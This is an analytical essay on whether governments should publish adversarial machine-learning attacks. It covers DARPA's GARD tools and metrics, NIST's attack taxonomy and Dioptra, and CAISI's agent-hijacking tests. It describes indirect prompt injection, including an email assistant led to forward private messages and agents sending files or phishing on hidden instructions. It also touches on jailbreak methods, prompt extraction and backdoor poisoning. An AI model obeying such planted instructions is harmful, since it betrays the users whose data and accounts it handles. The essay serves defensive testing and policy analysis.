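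Carlini and colleagues described the course's 24 exercises as real defenses from the literature, rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

In 2025 Carlini and colleagues used the exercises to test whether AI agents could break defenses without human help, a use DARPA had not mentioned. They compared the results with the agents' performance on 51 defenses in the original research code. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real defenses. The agent that did best on the real defenses broke 21% of them but only 54% of the exercises. In the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. These results are for the models of early 2025. The exercises leave out much of what makes real defenses hard to attack, including badly documented code, so success on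 them is little evidence that an agent can handle those difficulties.

### Two measures of a defense

In the solicitation, DARPA defined two metrics for how much GARD's defenses helped, both based on four accuracy measurements. N is the undefended model's accuracy without an attack, and P is its accuracy under attack. B is the accuracy under attack with the baseline defense, and M is the accuracy under attack with the new defense.

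The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defense restores:

DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares what the new defense restores with what the baseline restores:

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate normally and 10% accurate under attack. The baseline defense raises its accuracy under attack to 40%, and a new defense raises it to 58%. The attack lowers accuracy by 80 points and the new defense restores 48 of them, so DFOM is 48/80, or 0.6. The baseline restores 30, so DIBD is 48/30, or 1.6.

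For images, DARPA's DFOM target rose from 0.3 in the first phase to 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third, and its DIBD target rose from 1.3 to 2 to 3. The defense in the example would pass the first phase and fail the second. It could never pass the third, because a DIBD of 3 would require it to restore 90 points when the attack had taken only 80. Even a perfect defense, with a DFOM of 1, has a DIBD of (N − P)/(B − P), which here is about 2.7. The final target for images could therefore be met only where the baseline restored less than a third of the loss.

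For sound and video, the final DIBD target was 100, so the baseline could restore no more than 1% of the loss. DARPA evidently assumed that existing defenses for these media were close to useless. It noted in the solicitation that researchers had not yet published any physical attacks on audio systems or any defenses against them.

DIBD also depends heavily on the choice of baseline. If the baseline in the example had reached only 20%, the same new defense would have scored 4.8, above the final target, while leaving 32 points of accuracy unrecovered. DARPA suggested adversarial training (training the model on attacked inputs) as the baseline. Armory's documentation uses JPEG compression in several cases, which takes less compute and is generally weaker.

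DIBD cannot be calculated for some of Armory's published results. In the *So2Sat Multimodal Image Classification Baseline Evaluation*, which covers the scenario with optical and radar images, every attack reduced accuracy from 58.3% to zero, and accuracy stayed at zero with the baseline defense, so calculating DIBD would require dividing by zero.

Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation (Updated July 2021)* scores object detectors from 0 to 1 on how well they find real objects without reporting false ones. In four of its six tests, the baseline defense lowered the attacked detector's score, which makes the denominator of the DIBD fraction negative, so worse defenses get higher DIBD values. In one of these tests, the score was 0.184 without the defense and 0.146 with it. A new defense that raised the score to 0.222 would get a DIBD of −1, while one that lowered it to 0.108 would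 get 2, the second-phase target.

DFOM does not have this fault, but neither measure directly penalizes a defense for harming the model when nobody is attacking. The baseline in the satellite-image tests lowered the unattacked score from 0.284 to 0.232. Both measures also depend on the strength of the attack. DARPA warned about this for a simpler measure, N − M, on which a team could score better by testing a weak defense against a weak attack. It planned to judge the scores alongside other measures, including how much computing a defense requires and the attacker's level of access.

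### No public scores for GARD's own defenses

A street-scene test shows most clearly how far the baseline defense was from the final targets. The test uses an attacker's patch against a detector that combines a camera with a depth sensor. In Armory's published results, the detector scored 0.90 without an attack, 0.50 under attack, and 0.57 under attack with the baseline defense. The patch raised the number of false detections from about one per image to more than 22, and the baseline defense reduced that to about 14. A new defense would have had to score 0.71 to reach a DIBD of 3, and 0.88, nearly the score without an attack, to reach a DFOM of 0.95. The test used only 20 samples, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

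These tables give N, P and B, but not M for the defenses that GARD's university teams invented. DARPA does not appear to have published official scores against its targets for any phase. An outsider can download the testbed and measure a defense, but cannot tell from the public results whether GARD met its goals. This is an odd gap in a program that DARPA promoted as open testing. It also makes the argument for spreading GARD's defenses early harder to judge, because the size of the improvement is not public.

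### Armory passes to the Pentagon's testers

Before DARPA's funding ended, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office began sponsoring work on GARD's tools through its Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a program that builds software for testing the military's AI. In 2023 Two Six began developing a version of Armory for JATIC, starting from a direct copy of the GARD code.

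Two Six Technologies at first kept this version on a closed server. In *Armory open-source strategy*, a memo to JATIC's leaders, the company explained that it had done so because the Pentagon office had not yet decided how JATIC should handle open source. It proposed that the JATIC version replace the GARD one on GitHub by the end of 2023, under the same permissive license. The public copy would be authoritative, and JATIC's internal server would copy from it. Planning notes would stay on the internal server so that they did not "accidentally bleed out".

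The memo is a rare record of a contractor asking a Pentagon office to openly release a collection of attack tools. Most of it covers package names, release dates and how to keep two servers synchronized. The only security risk Two Six considered was that an outsider might slip bad code into Armory, and it promised that its own staff would review every contribution. The memo did not discuss what an opponent might do with the software, perhaps because the GARD version had already been public for years.

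The change went ahead, and the public successor is called armory-library. Two Six Technologies credits both the DARPA contract and an Army contract for JATIC. The new version runs without containers, and programmers call it from their own code. It still tests a model on normal data, under attack, and under attack with a defense. But it covers less than the GARD version, which already had a large set of poisoning tests. According to the project's own description, reproduced in the Ecosyste.ms directory entry *armory-library*, the software specializes in evasion, with poisoning planned for later releases.

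According to the same description, GARD "focused on government and military use cases". This claim does not fit the limits DARPA set in 2019 and may reflect the later sponsor's interests.

IBM made a second tool for JATIC called the Hardened Extension of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (HEART), a selection of ART's attacks and measures for people who test AI for the Defense Department. Its documentation sorts the methods by whether an attacker could carry them out physically, what kind of change they make, and whether they need white-box or black-box access. IBM added guides, a common format that lets HEART work with JATIC's other tools, and an application for testers who write little code. The conference presentation *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation* gives drones and surveillance as examples of HEART's intended uses.

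HEART is as open as ART, the toolbox it came from, and IBM's *heart-library* gives instructions for installing it from the company's public code page. The Pentagon therefore sponsored an open attack library for military testing. This was a smaller step than it may sound, because HEART's attacks come from ART and only the selection, guidance and interface are specifically military. A tester can run HEART on a drone's software inside a closed network and keep the results secret.

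### Maintenance in 2026

The GARD version of Armory is finished, and its developers have made no changes to it for more than two years. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* reproduces a notice that only GARD's own researchers should use this version and that everyone else should use armory-library.

The successor also sees little activity. Its last recorded change was around the middle of 2025, and three people had made 73 changes in the year before Ecosyste.ms's count. It had 61 downloads a month, fewer than the abandoned version's 227. It requires ART 1.15.1, although IBM and its partners had reached 1.20.1 by July 2025, so new users get an old set of attacks.

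HEART was more active for a time. piwheels lists twelve releases of *heart-library* between April 2024 and July 2025, the last being version 0.7.0. It is less clear whether IBM has kept up that pace in 2026.

ART, the part of the GARD release that existed before GARD, has far more users than either. By June 2026, pepy.tech had recorded 1.9 million downloads of the *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* package, including 27,716 in the previous 30 days. Automated systems account for some of these downloads, but not enough to explain the difference from Armory.

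Development of the toolbox has slowed as well. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0* reports that the release added support for newer object detectors and removed two old frameworks, along with the attacks that worked only on them. Version 1.20.1 followed on July 7, 2025, and was still the latest in June 2026. The code last changed on December 12, 2025, according to Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*, and OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* showed no later change as of June 9, 2026.

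By then the toolbox, which Draper had hoped to use to spread new defenses like security updates, had a security flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229* describes the flaw, which is in a component that loads models for testing and affects every version through 1.20.1. If an attacker gets a tester to load a malicious model file, the attacker's code runs on the tester's computer. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) rated the flaw high in severity when the report was opened on May 12. On July 8 the report was still open and listed no fixed version.

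## NIST's published taxonomy of attacks

DARPA released working attack code through GARD. NIST instead published a taxonomy, an ordered classification of attacks with agreed names and definitions. It contains no code, and anyone can download it for free.

### From the 2019 draft to the 2025 edition

NIST released the first version, a draft numbered NIST IR 8269, on October 30, 2019, about eight months after DARPA invited bids for GARD. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues compiled the draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), from more than a dozen published surveys of the field. Tabassi worked at NIST and the other four authors at MITRE. They kept the themes and terms that appeared most often, and where definitions varied they preferred recent, general and widely used ones. NIST gave the public until December 16 to comment, according to its notice announcing the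 draft (NIST, 2019).

Tabassi and colleagues divided the field into attacks, defenses and consequences. They treated consequences separately because an attack's result also depends on the defense and may not be what the attacker intended. Most research at the time concerned systems such as image classifiers, and their draft had no category for chatbots.

NIST withdrew this draft on March 8, 2023, without finalizing it, and replaced it with a new draft, Oprea and Vassilev's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), which stayed open for comment for almost seven months. The first final edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), came out in January 2024. The current edition, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), came out in March 2025 and added a numbered index of attacks and a section on agents, which are programs that use a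 language model to choose and carry out a series of actions.

Some of the vocabulary changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 edition listed "abuse" as one of an attacker's possible goals. It meant turning a system to the attacker's own purposes through material the system reads, for example by planting text on one web page so that a chatbot recommends a fraudulent website. The 2025 edition moved these attacks to the integrity category and replaced "abuse" with "misuse", which means getting around the owner's restrictions on what a system may produce. A company that had organized its security checks around the 2024 terms would have had to relabel some of them 14 months later, which is a real drawback for a document meant to establish a common language.

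In March 2025 NIST said it planned to update the report annually. In *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, conference slides from that spring, Vassilev (2025) also described it as "maintained annually" and included a placeholder for the next edition. No 2026 edition seems to have appeared. In mid-November 2026, NIST's page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues named no successor. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), an entry in an international directory of AI policies, also gives the 2025 edition; an analyst updated the entry in May. The section on agents probably most needs updating, since it is two paragraphs long and describes research on agent security as still in its early stages.

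### How the 2025 edition classifies an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify each attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life when the attack happens, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

The taxonomy distinguishes two types of AI system. Predictive AI assigns a label or a number to an input, as when a classifier labels a photograph "stop sign". Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. The taxonomy also classifies attacks by whether they occur during training, as poisoning does, or during deployment, as evasion does.

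An attacker can aim to break a system's availability, integrity or privacy. An availability attack denies other people timely and reliable use of the system. An integrity attack makes the system produce output that suits the attacker, such as a wrong label or a false summary. A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data, the model or, in generative systems, the private material that the model can read. A fourth goal, misuse, applies only to generative AI and involves getting the system to produce something its owner has tried to block.

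Capabilities are what the attacker can control. With a predictive system, an attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs that reach the model after training. The attacker may also have query access, the ability to send inputs and see the outputs. The taxonomy also lists "label limit" as a capability, although it is a restriction on attackers who can alter training examples but cannot choose their labels. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds "resource control", the ability to change documents or web pages that the model will read while it runs.

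Besides white-box and black-box attackers, NIST's taxonomy describes gray-box attackers, who might know a model's design but not its parameters, or its parameters but not its training data. It acknowledges that white-box attacks rely on strong assumptions, and says the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst possible adversary.

### The numbered index

Every entry in the index has a code that starts with "NISTAML". The first two digits after the point usually show the attacker's goal, and the third identifies the attack. Evasion, for instance, is NISTAML.022, in which "02" stands for integrity and the final "2" for evasion.

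| Group | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| .01 Availability | Model poisoning (.011), clean-label poisoning (.012), data poisoning (.013), energy-latency (.014) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018) |
| .02 Integrity | Clean-label poisoning (.012), clean-label backdoor (.021), evasion (.022), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), black-box evasion (.025), model poisoning (.026) | Data poisoning (.013), indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), targeted poisoning (.024), misaligned outputs (.027) |
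| .03 Privacy | Model extraction (.031), reconstruction (.032), membership inference (.033), property inference (.034) | Indirect prompt injection (.015), prompt injection (.018), backdoor poisoning (.023), membership inference (.033), prompt extraction (.035), leaking information from user interactions (.036), training data attacks (.037), data extraction (.038), compromising connected resources (.039) |
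| .04 Misuse | None | Prompt injection (.018) |
| .05 Supply chain | Model poisoning (.051) | Model poisoning (.051) |

In clean-label poisoning, the attacker alters training examples but leaves their labels correct. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that the attacker plants during training and later triggers with a chosen pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. Energy-latency attacks slow a system by making it do extra computation. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data, while property inference reveals something about the data as a whole, such as the share of records with a sensitive attribute.

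An attack that serves several goals normally keeps one number. Prompt injection is .018 wherever it appears, although it can break availability, integrity or privacy, or enable misuse. Model poisoning is an exception, with three numbers. The supply-chain group does not fit the scheme either, because a supply chain is a route into a system, not a goal. The index omits .016 and .017, which the body of the report uses for ways of disrupting a generative system through planted instructions.

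### Classifying two attacks

Vassilev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers stuck black and white stickers on road signs so that a classifier misread them. The classifier is a predictive system because it chooses from a fixed set of labels. The attack takes place at the deployment stage, after training. Its goal is to violate integrity, since the attacker wants a wrong answer. The attacker needs control over the model's inputs, which the stickers provide by changing what the camera sees. Vassilev and colleagues discuss the experiment under white-box attacks, the category for attackers who know the model in full. The attack is therefore classified as evasion (NISTAML.022). If the attacker could only send pictures to the classifier and see its answers, they would have query access and very little knowledge, and the attack would be black-box evasion (NISTAML.025).

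For a generative example, suppose an email program's built-in assistant reads a user's messages and can send replies. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and forwards private messages to the attacker. The system is generative because the assistant writes text, and this is again a deployment-stage attack because the assistant is already in use. The attacker never deals with the assistant directly but can put text where the assistant will read it, which is resource control. The attacker needs to know little more than that the assistant reads incoming mail, so the attack is close to black-box. The attacker's goal is to breach privacy.

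The general class is NISTAML.015, indirect prompt injection, and the more specific entry is NISTAML.039, compromising connected resources. If the email had instead made the assistant send copies of the same instructions to everyone in the user's address book, NIST would count it as an integrity attack, but it would still fall under NISTAML.015. A precise reference to an attack on a generative system may therefore have to give the attacker's goal as well as the number.

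### What an attacker could learn from it

The main text is 60 pages long and cites about 450 works. For a typical attack on an image classifier, Vassilev and colleagues give its name, the access it requires, the basic idea in a sentence or two, and a citation. The description omits the code, settings and test data a reader would need to run the attack. An attacker would also need to know which model the target system uses, how to reach it, and whether the method works against it, and the report includes none of this. It also does not rank attacks by cost or chance of success.

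Attacks on language models are different because they may consist only of words. The taxonomy describes general ways of getting around a model's restrictions, such as asking it to play a role or disguising a request in an unusual encoding. It also includes one short query from a small set that researchers used to make models reveal their hidden instructions. For some combinations of model and dataset, the set recovered more than 60% of those instructions. A description of such an attack can be nearly enough to carry it out, so a rule against publishing code would restrict very little.

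The report also directs readers to public tools, including two software libraries for membership inference, several collections of test prompts, and the programs Garak and PyRIT, which help developers look for weaknesses in their models. It refers readers to ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks, for other examples.

NIST's report adds almost nothing to what expert attackers can already do. It counts more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted to one online archive between 2021 and July 2024. New attackers gain more, because the report sorts this literature and identifies the methods that still work, but new defenders gain the same benefit.

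The few real cases in the taxonomy also suggest that attackers of predictive systems have not depended on the research literature. Researchers examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) had marked as uncertain, and found 100 that someone had altered to fool it. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using the mathematical methods common in academic papers. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me counted over 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition checks, some with masks and others with pictures of other people. These cases are several years old and are weak evidence about language models, where published methods are easy to copy.

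NIST's taxonomy acknowledges that publishing a tool can be dangerous. It warns that open-source software for poisoning image collections, meant to help artists protect their work, increases the risk of large-scale attacks. It does not apply the same reasoning to itself or to the testing tools it recommends.

NIST's taxonomy lists measures that might help operators of language models make attacks harder, including limits on public information about the system, though these limits can also get in the way of legitimate users. NIST is open about types of attack but sees some value in secrecy about a particular system. DARPA made a similar distinction in GARD when it allowed published attacks and excluded military targets.

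### NIST's reasons for publishing

NIST's first reason for publishing the taxonomy is to establish a common language for later standards and practice guides. Computer security specialists and machine learning researchers use different words for the same things. Security specialists use "confidentiality" for keeping any information secret. In machine learning, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, "privacy" has come to cover both leaks of personal data and theft of the model's parameters. A buyer who asked for protection against "privacy attacks" could easily receive a product that guards against only one.

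Another reason is to warn developers and their customers. In the January 2024 announcement, NIST advised them to be wary of anyone who claims to have a foolproof defense, and Vassilev said that people who deny the unsolved theoretical problems "are selling snake oil." In the report, Vassilev and colleagues used the word "foolproof" more narrowly, about protecting models from adversarial prompting, but they also called the design of defenses in general "ad hoc and fallible", which supports the broader warning. The 2025 edition cites findings that current generative models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection.

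Vassilev gave a third reason in the announcement, where he said that NIST was encouraging the community to produce better defenses.

None of these reasons addresses what an opponent might do with the report. This is less surprising at NIST than it would be at DARPA, because NIST's mission is to support American industry through measurement and standards. In the 2019 draft, it described its information technology laboratory as responsible for protecting federal information "other than national security-related". Its guidance on attacks is voluntary, so it has an effect only if companies read it and choose to follow it. DARPA could have restricted GARD's software to selected users, but NIST could not restrict a common language in the same way, because a secret vocabulary would be useless.

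NIST also relies on public comments to develop the taxonomy. In 2023, Oprea and Vassilev asked the public what the latest attacks were, which defenses were likely to last, and what new terms needed standard definitions, and Vassilev repeated the questions in 2025. NIST states in its final editions that all comments are subject to release under the Freedom of Information Act. The process therefore suits researchers who want to publicize an attack, but not someone who wants to report an unpublished weakness in a product privately.

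Much of the expertise came from outside the US government. Six people wrote the 2025 edition, including Alina Oprea of Northeastern University and Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Another, Maia Hamin, worked at the US AI Safety Institute, which was then part of NIST. Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson were at Robust Intelligence, an AI security company, for the 2024 edition and at Cisco for the 2025 edition. Both had a commercial interest in persuading developers to take attacks seriously, so the report's emphasis warrants some caution, although it cites published work for its claims. Because much of the expertise was external and the material came from the open literature, NIST would have gained little by restricting the report.

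### Publishing attacks that have no reliable defense

Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the manufacturer first and publish after a fix is available. This practice depends on a fix being possible, and Vassilev and colleagues give several reasons to think that some attacks on AI may never have a complete fix.

Like Draper, they contrast the field with cryptography. The machine learning methods in wide use have no proofs of security, and researchers have instead begun to prove limits on what defenses can do. One of these results concerns detectors, which try to recognize altered inputs and reject them. Florian Tramèr showed that this is essentially as hard as classifying the altered inputs correctly. Vassilev and colleagues stated the result more precisely in 2024, writing that a detector that worked for every change up to a size ε could, with enough computing time,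 be turned into a classifier that resists every change up to ε/2.

Another result is that if a language model has any probability of behaving in an unwanted way, some prompt exists that will trigger the behavior. Training that makes the behavior rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to attack, though the prompt may be hard for an attacker to find.

If some attacks have no complete fix, waiting for one could mean keeping them secret forever, while developers go on building products without knowing about the danger. Developers can act on a warning even when they cannot repair the model. NIST's taxonomy suggests designing systems on the assumption that the model will sometimes obey an attacker, for example by denying it access to sensitive data or dividing the work among several models with different permissions. To do this, a developer has to know that indirect prompt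 injection exists and roughly what it can achieve, but does not need a working example. This is a good argument for publishing a taxonomy and a weaker one for releasing a library of attack code.

The limits also weaken one of NIST's reasons for publishing the taxonomy, which is to encourage people to invent better defenses. Where a complete defense is impossible, new ones can provide only partial protection. The taxonomy still treats partial protection as valuable, because testing a model before release can close off many attacks and make the rest harder than most attackers are able or willing to attempt. But if security depends on how much effort an attack takes, anything that saves attackers effort reduces it. The taxonomy does not discuss this drawback, which is probably small for a classification of known methods and larger for ready-made tools.

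Research that tests defenses gives publication firmer support. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner defeated ten methods of detecting altered inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues defeated 13 published defenses by designing an attack for each. Without public work on attacks stronger than those the inventors had tried, users might still trust these defenses. But the failures were exposed by detailed research papers, so these studies are better evidence for publishing full methods than for publishing a taxonomy.

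According to the NIST paper, researchers also test defenses under such different assumptions that nobody can compare the results. A taxonomy can help with this. If everyone described the attacker's capabilities and knowledge in the same terms, a reader could at least see that one defense had faced a white-box attacker and another only a black-box one. The paper also recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together. Under the paper's standard, one defense is clearly better than another only if it improves on at least one of these without losing on the other. DARPA's two scores for GARD fall short of this standard because they do not directly count lost accuracy on normal inputs.

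"No foolproof defense" also covers very different situations. Against membership inference, there is a method with a mathematical guarantee. It is called differential privacy, and it adds carefully measured randomness to a computation so that no single record has much influence on the result. In its basic form, a procedure M satisfies the definition if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set of results S,

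P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here ε measures the loss of privacy, not the size of a change to an image. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by only about 10%. But strong privacy makes models less accurate, so organizations often choose much larger values. The 2020 US census release used 19.61. At that value, the formula allows the probabilities to differ by a factor of more than 300 million, although the protection in practice may be much better. Differential privacy also doesn't stop an attacker from copying the model itself.

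Randomized smoothing is a partial defense against evasion. The classifier makes many predictions on noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. This can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the answer, but usually only for some inputs and with some loss of accuracy. NIST's taxonomy describes many defenses against prompt injection, but none with a comparable guarantee for language models in general use. Publishing an attack without waiting is therefore easiest to justify for membership inference, because developers can respond at once, and hardest for prompt injection, where the attacks are also the easiest to copy.

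### The discussion of open models in 2024

The 2024 edition had a section called "The Open vs. Closed Model Dilemma", but no heading in the 2025 edition corresponds to it. The section discussed whether developers should release powerful models to the public, but not whether researchers should publish attacks.

Vassilev and colleagues wrote that open models give more people access to the technology, let smaller organizations compete, and allow scientists to reproduce one another's results. But researchers had already shown how easily someone could use an open model for purposes its developers had not intended, and Vassilev and colleagues found the prospect of malicious people using powerful AI very concerning. They asked whether open models "should be allowed" and offered two precedents. Society accepts public access to strong cryptography even though criminals can use it, but has judged uncontrolled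 genetic engineering too dangerous for open access. They did not say which precedent AI should follow, only that the people involved should settle the question before models became too powerful for the answer to matter.

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues treat openness as a technical factor in what an attacker can do. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone can modify the model and remove its safety training. Attackers can also use white-box access to develop prompts that sometimes work on closed models. The authors no longer ask whether developers should release such models. More generally, they state that they deliberately leave aside how organizations should make decisions in light of the attacks. Dropping the question of release fits a document meant to supply terms for other people's rules, but it also removed the taxonomy's closest thing to an official discussion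 of when openness is too dangerous.

### Use in other standards and by other bodies

The taxonomy creates no legal duties, so its influence depends on other organizations adopting its terms. NIST said the 2024 edition was meant to help organizations apply its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for those that build or use AI. Vassilev said people could use the index to cite a particular attack or defense in other documents, and that it would help companies build compliance-checking products and universities design courses. He also said NIST was working on threats to agents with OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks. NIST has itself tested agent hijacking, a form of indirect prompt injection.

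The UK's AI Security Institute helped write the 2025 edition. A national contact point added that edition to the OECD directory in May 2026. The listing makes it easier for other governments to find, but is not evidence that any of them has based rules on it.

Organizations that cite NIST's numbers need them to be correct and stable. In June 2025, NIST reported an error on page x of the report by Vassilev and colleagues, the first page of the index. In November 2026, the report's web page still left the correction to a future revision.

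## NIST's open test software

NIST's taxonomy leaves out attack code, which NIST supplies through Dioptra, a testbed it opened to the public in 2022. In January 2025, NIST's US AI Safety Institute went further and reported the effectiveness of attacks its staff had helped invent.

### What a user does with Dioptra

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence built Dioptra. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) described it as a testbed for evaluating attacks and defenses under diverse conditions. A NIST spokesperson quoted in SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing* said that open-source development began in 2022 but that the software remained a trial version until July 26, 2024.

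Like DARPA's Armory, Dioptra lets a user combine a dataset, a model, an attack and a defense, and replace any one of them between tests. NIST built the software partly to make these combinations easier to explore. Three models, three datasets, five attacks and four defenses make 180 combinations, and a defense that works in one may fail in another. The 2024 version added a web interface, user accounts and a record of where every element of an experiment came from, so that someone else can repeat the test and check the result.

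Dioptra covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, along with defenses that change how a model learns or clean up its inputs.

Suppose a hospital is considering buying a program that classifies scans, and the seller claims it resists altered images. The hospital's engineers could load the model and some scans, measure its accuracy, run an evasion attack and measure again. They could then try an attack the seller had not mentioned.

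### Checking what developers claim

NIST lists the July 2024 release among its work under President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *NIST makes good on Biden's executive order on AI* (2024), the order directed NIST to help with model testing, and NIST published Dioptra and four other AI items on the order's 270th day. NIST said in its announcement that government agencies and small and medium-sized businesses could use the software to "assess AI developers' claims about their systems' performance" (quoted in ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models*).

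Draper had made a similar point about the commercial AI that the armed forces buy, and NIST's version includes civilian agencies and smaller businesses. This is a good reason to publish working attacks, because buyers cannot check a claim of robustness with only an attack's name and definition. It is also a reason to release the attacks publicly, since there are too many of these buyers to vet individually.

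The software only partly served this purpose. In 2024 it worked only on models users could download and run themselves, according to Best of AI's *NIST releases a tool for testing AI model risk*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. A small business that used OpenAI's GPT-4o over the internet could not test it with Dioptra and still had to trust OpenAI.

NIST has also widened the software's purpose. Booth and colleagues wrote about security in 2021, but NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform*, a catalog entry updated in September 2024, covers trustworthy AI in general, including fairness, privacy and whether people can understand a system's answers. The current documentation presents attacks on predictive AI as a "motivating example" for the platform and does not mention that an attacker might use the software too.

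### The agent-hijacking tests

The US AI Safety Institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and its account of the January 2025 tests, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, now appears under CAISI's name. Agent hijacking is indirect prompt injection against an agent. Agents are vulnerable because they usually receive their developer's instructions and outside material as one input.

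The institute used AgentDojo, an open-source test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings: an office workspace, a travel service, the messaging program Slack and a bank. Each scenario pairs a user's legitimate task with an attacker's task. The UK AI Security Institute's *AgentDojo* page describes one pair in which the user wants the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice, and the attacker wants it to send Alice a link. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

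The agents ran on the upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October 2024. It was among the best models at resisting the attacks supplied with AgentDojo, the strongest of which succeeded in only 11% of cases. Staff from the American institute and red teamers from the British one then devised new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the workspace tasks and tested them on other tasks they had set aside, to check that the attacks worked beyond the examples used to develop them. The strongest new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the three other settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the setting in which an agent works.

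The institute also gave the attacker more harmful goals. The agent frequently obeyed hidden instructions to run a program from an untrusted website, to send all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or to email a personalized phishing message to everyone the user was due to meet.

Repeating the attacks also raised the average success rate across five attacker tasks, from 57% on a single attempt to 80% when the institute made 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate after 25 attempts would be almost 100%. The agent must therefore have resisted some attacks fairly consistently while others worked right away. The averages don't show this difference, which matters because the tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

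These results come from one model, now two years old, in a simulated setting, so they are better evidence about how to test agents than about how safe any agent is today.

### Scores without the attacks

The institute published the test design, the scores and its improvements to AgentDojo. The catalog entry for the code, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, lists four additions: a link to the UK institute's evaluation software, corrections to existing tasks, new attacker tasks involving data theft, and a setting for testing whether an agent will run an attacker's program. The new attacks are not on the list. Neither the entry nor the institute's account mentions withholding them, so the institute may have left them out for security reasons or simply because it didn't think they would be useful to other researchers.

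DARPA had allowed only published attacks in GARD, so its release added little to what attackers could already do. In this case, a government body helped invent stronger attacks and announced that they usually worked on a named commercial product. These attacks consist of text, so withholding the text removed most of what an attacker could have used. Attackers could still learn from the announcement that the model was worth the effort and that an attack developed in one setting would probably work in others, though its advice to keep trying added little to what they already knew.

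Users of the model learned that the earlier figure was far too reassuring. Under GARD's rule, the institute would have reported 11% and stopped. A test limited to published attacks can reveal weaknesses but can't show that a system is strong, because a developer may have trained the model to resist those attacks.

Without the new attacks, outside researchers cannot repeat the measurement or find out whether a defense would have stopped those attacks. NIST released Dioptra so that people could check developers' claims, but readers cannot check the institute's 81% figure for themselves.

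### CAISI's agent-security work in 2026

In January 2026, CAISI (2026) asked the public for ways to measure and improve the security of AI agents, and named hijacking and backdoors among the threats. It also helped analyze a much larger set of attacks, from a competition run by the AI security company Gray Swan.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final reply to the user. Attacks succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are lower than the 2025 figure of 81%, but they include every contestant's failed attempts, while the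 2025 figure is for the single strongest attack.

Three CAISI staff members co-wrote the paper. The group published its test software without the attacks. It released 95 of the 2,679 successful attacks in its collection, or about 3.5%, all of them against Alibaba's Qwen, an open-weight model that anyone can download. None of the 95 worked on any of the closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. Participating AI companies received the attacks on their own models and on the open-weight ones, and CAISI and the UK institute received everything. Other researchers can request a test against the full collection.

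The competition's results support this way of dividing the material. CAISI explained in its summary that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the reverse. The attacks most dangerous to publish are therefore those that beat the most robust models, and the group published none of them. People who run Qwen got less protection, because the attacks on it are public and no company can repair the copies that users have downloaded.

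CAISI has kept more of its own tests private. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers an open-weight Chinese model, used a private benchmark called HijackEval. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks on practice scenarios, selected the best of each kind, and ran those on new scenarios. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used its own automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the closed American ones. As in 2025, the published attacks alone would have made the model look safer than it was. But the automated test covered only one attacker task, and CAISI called the model only "potentially" more robust.

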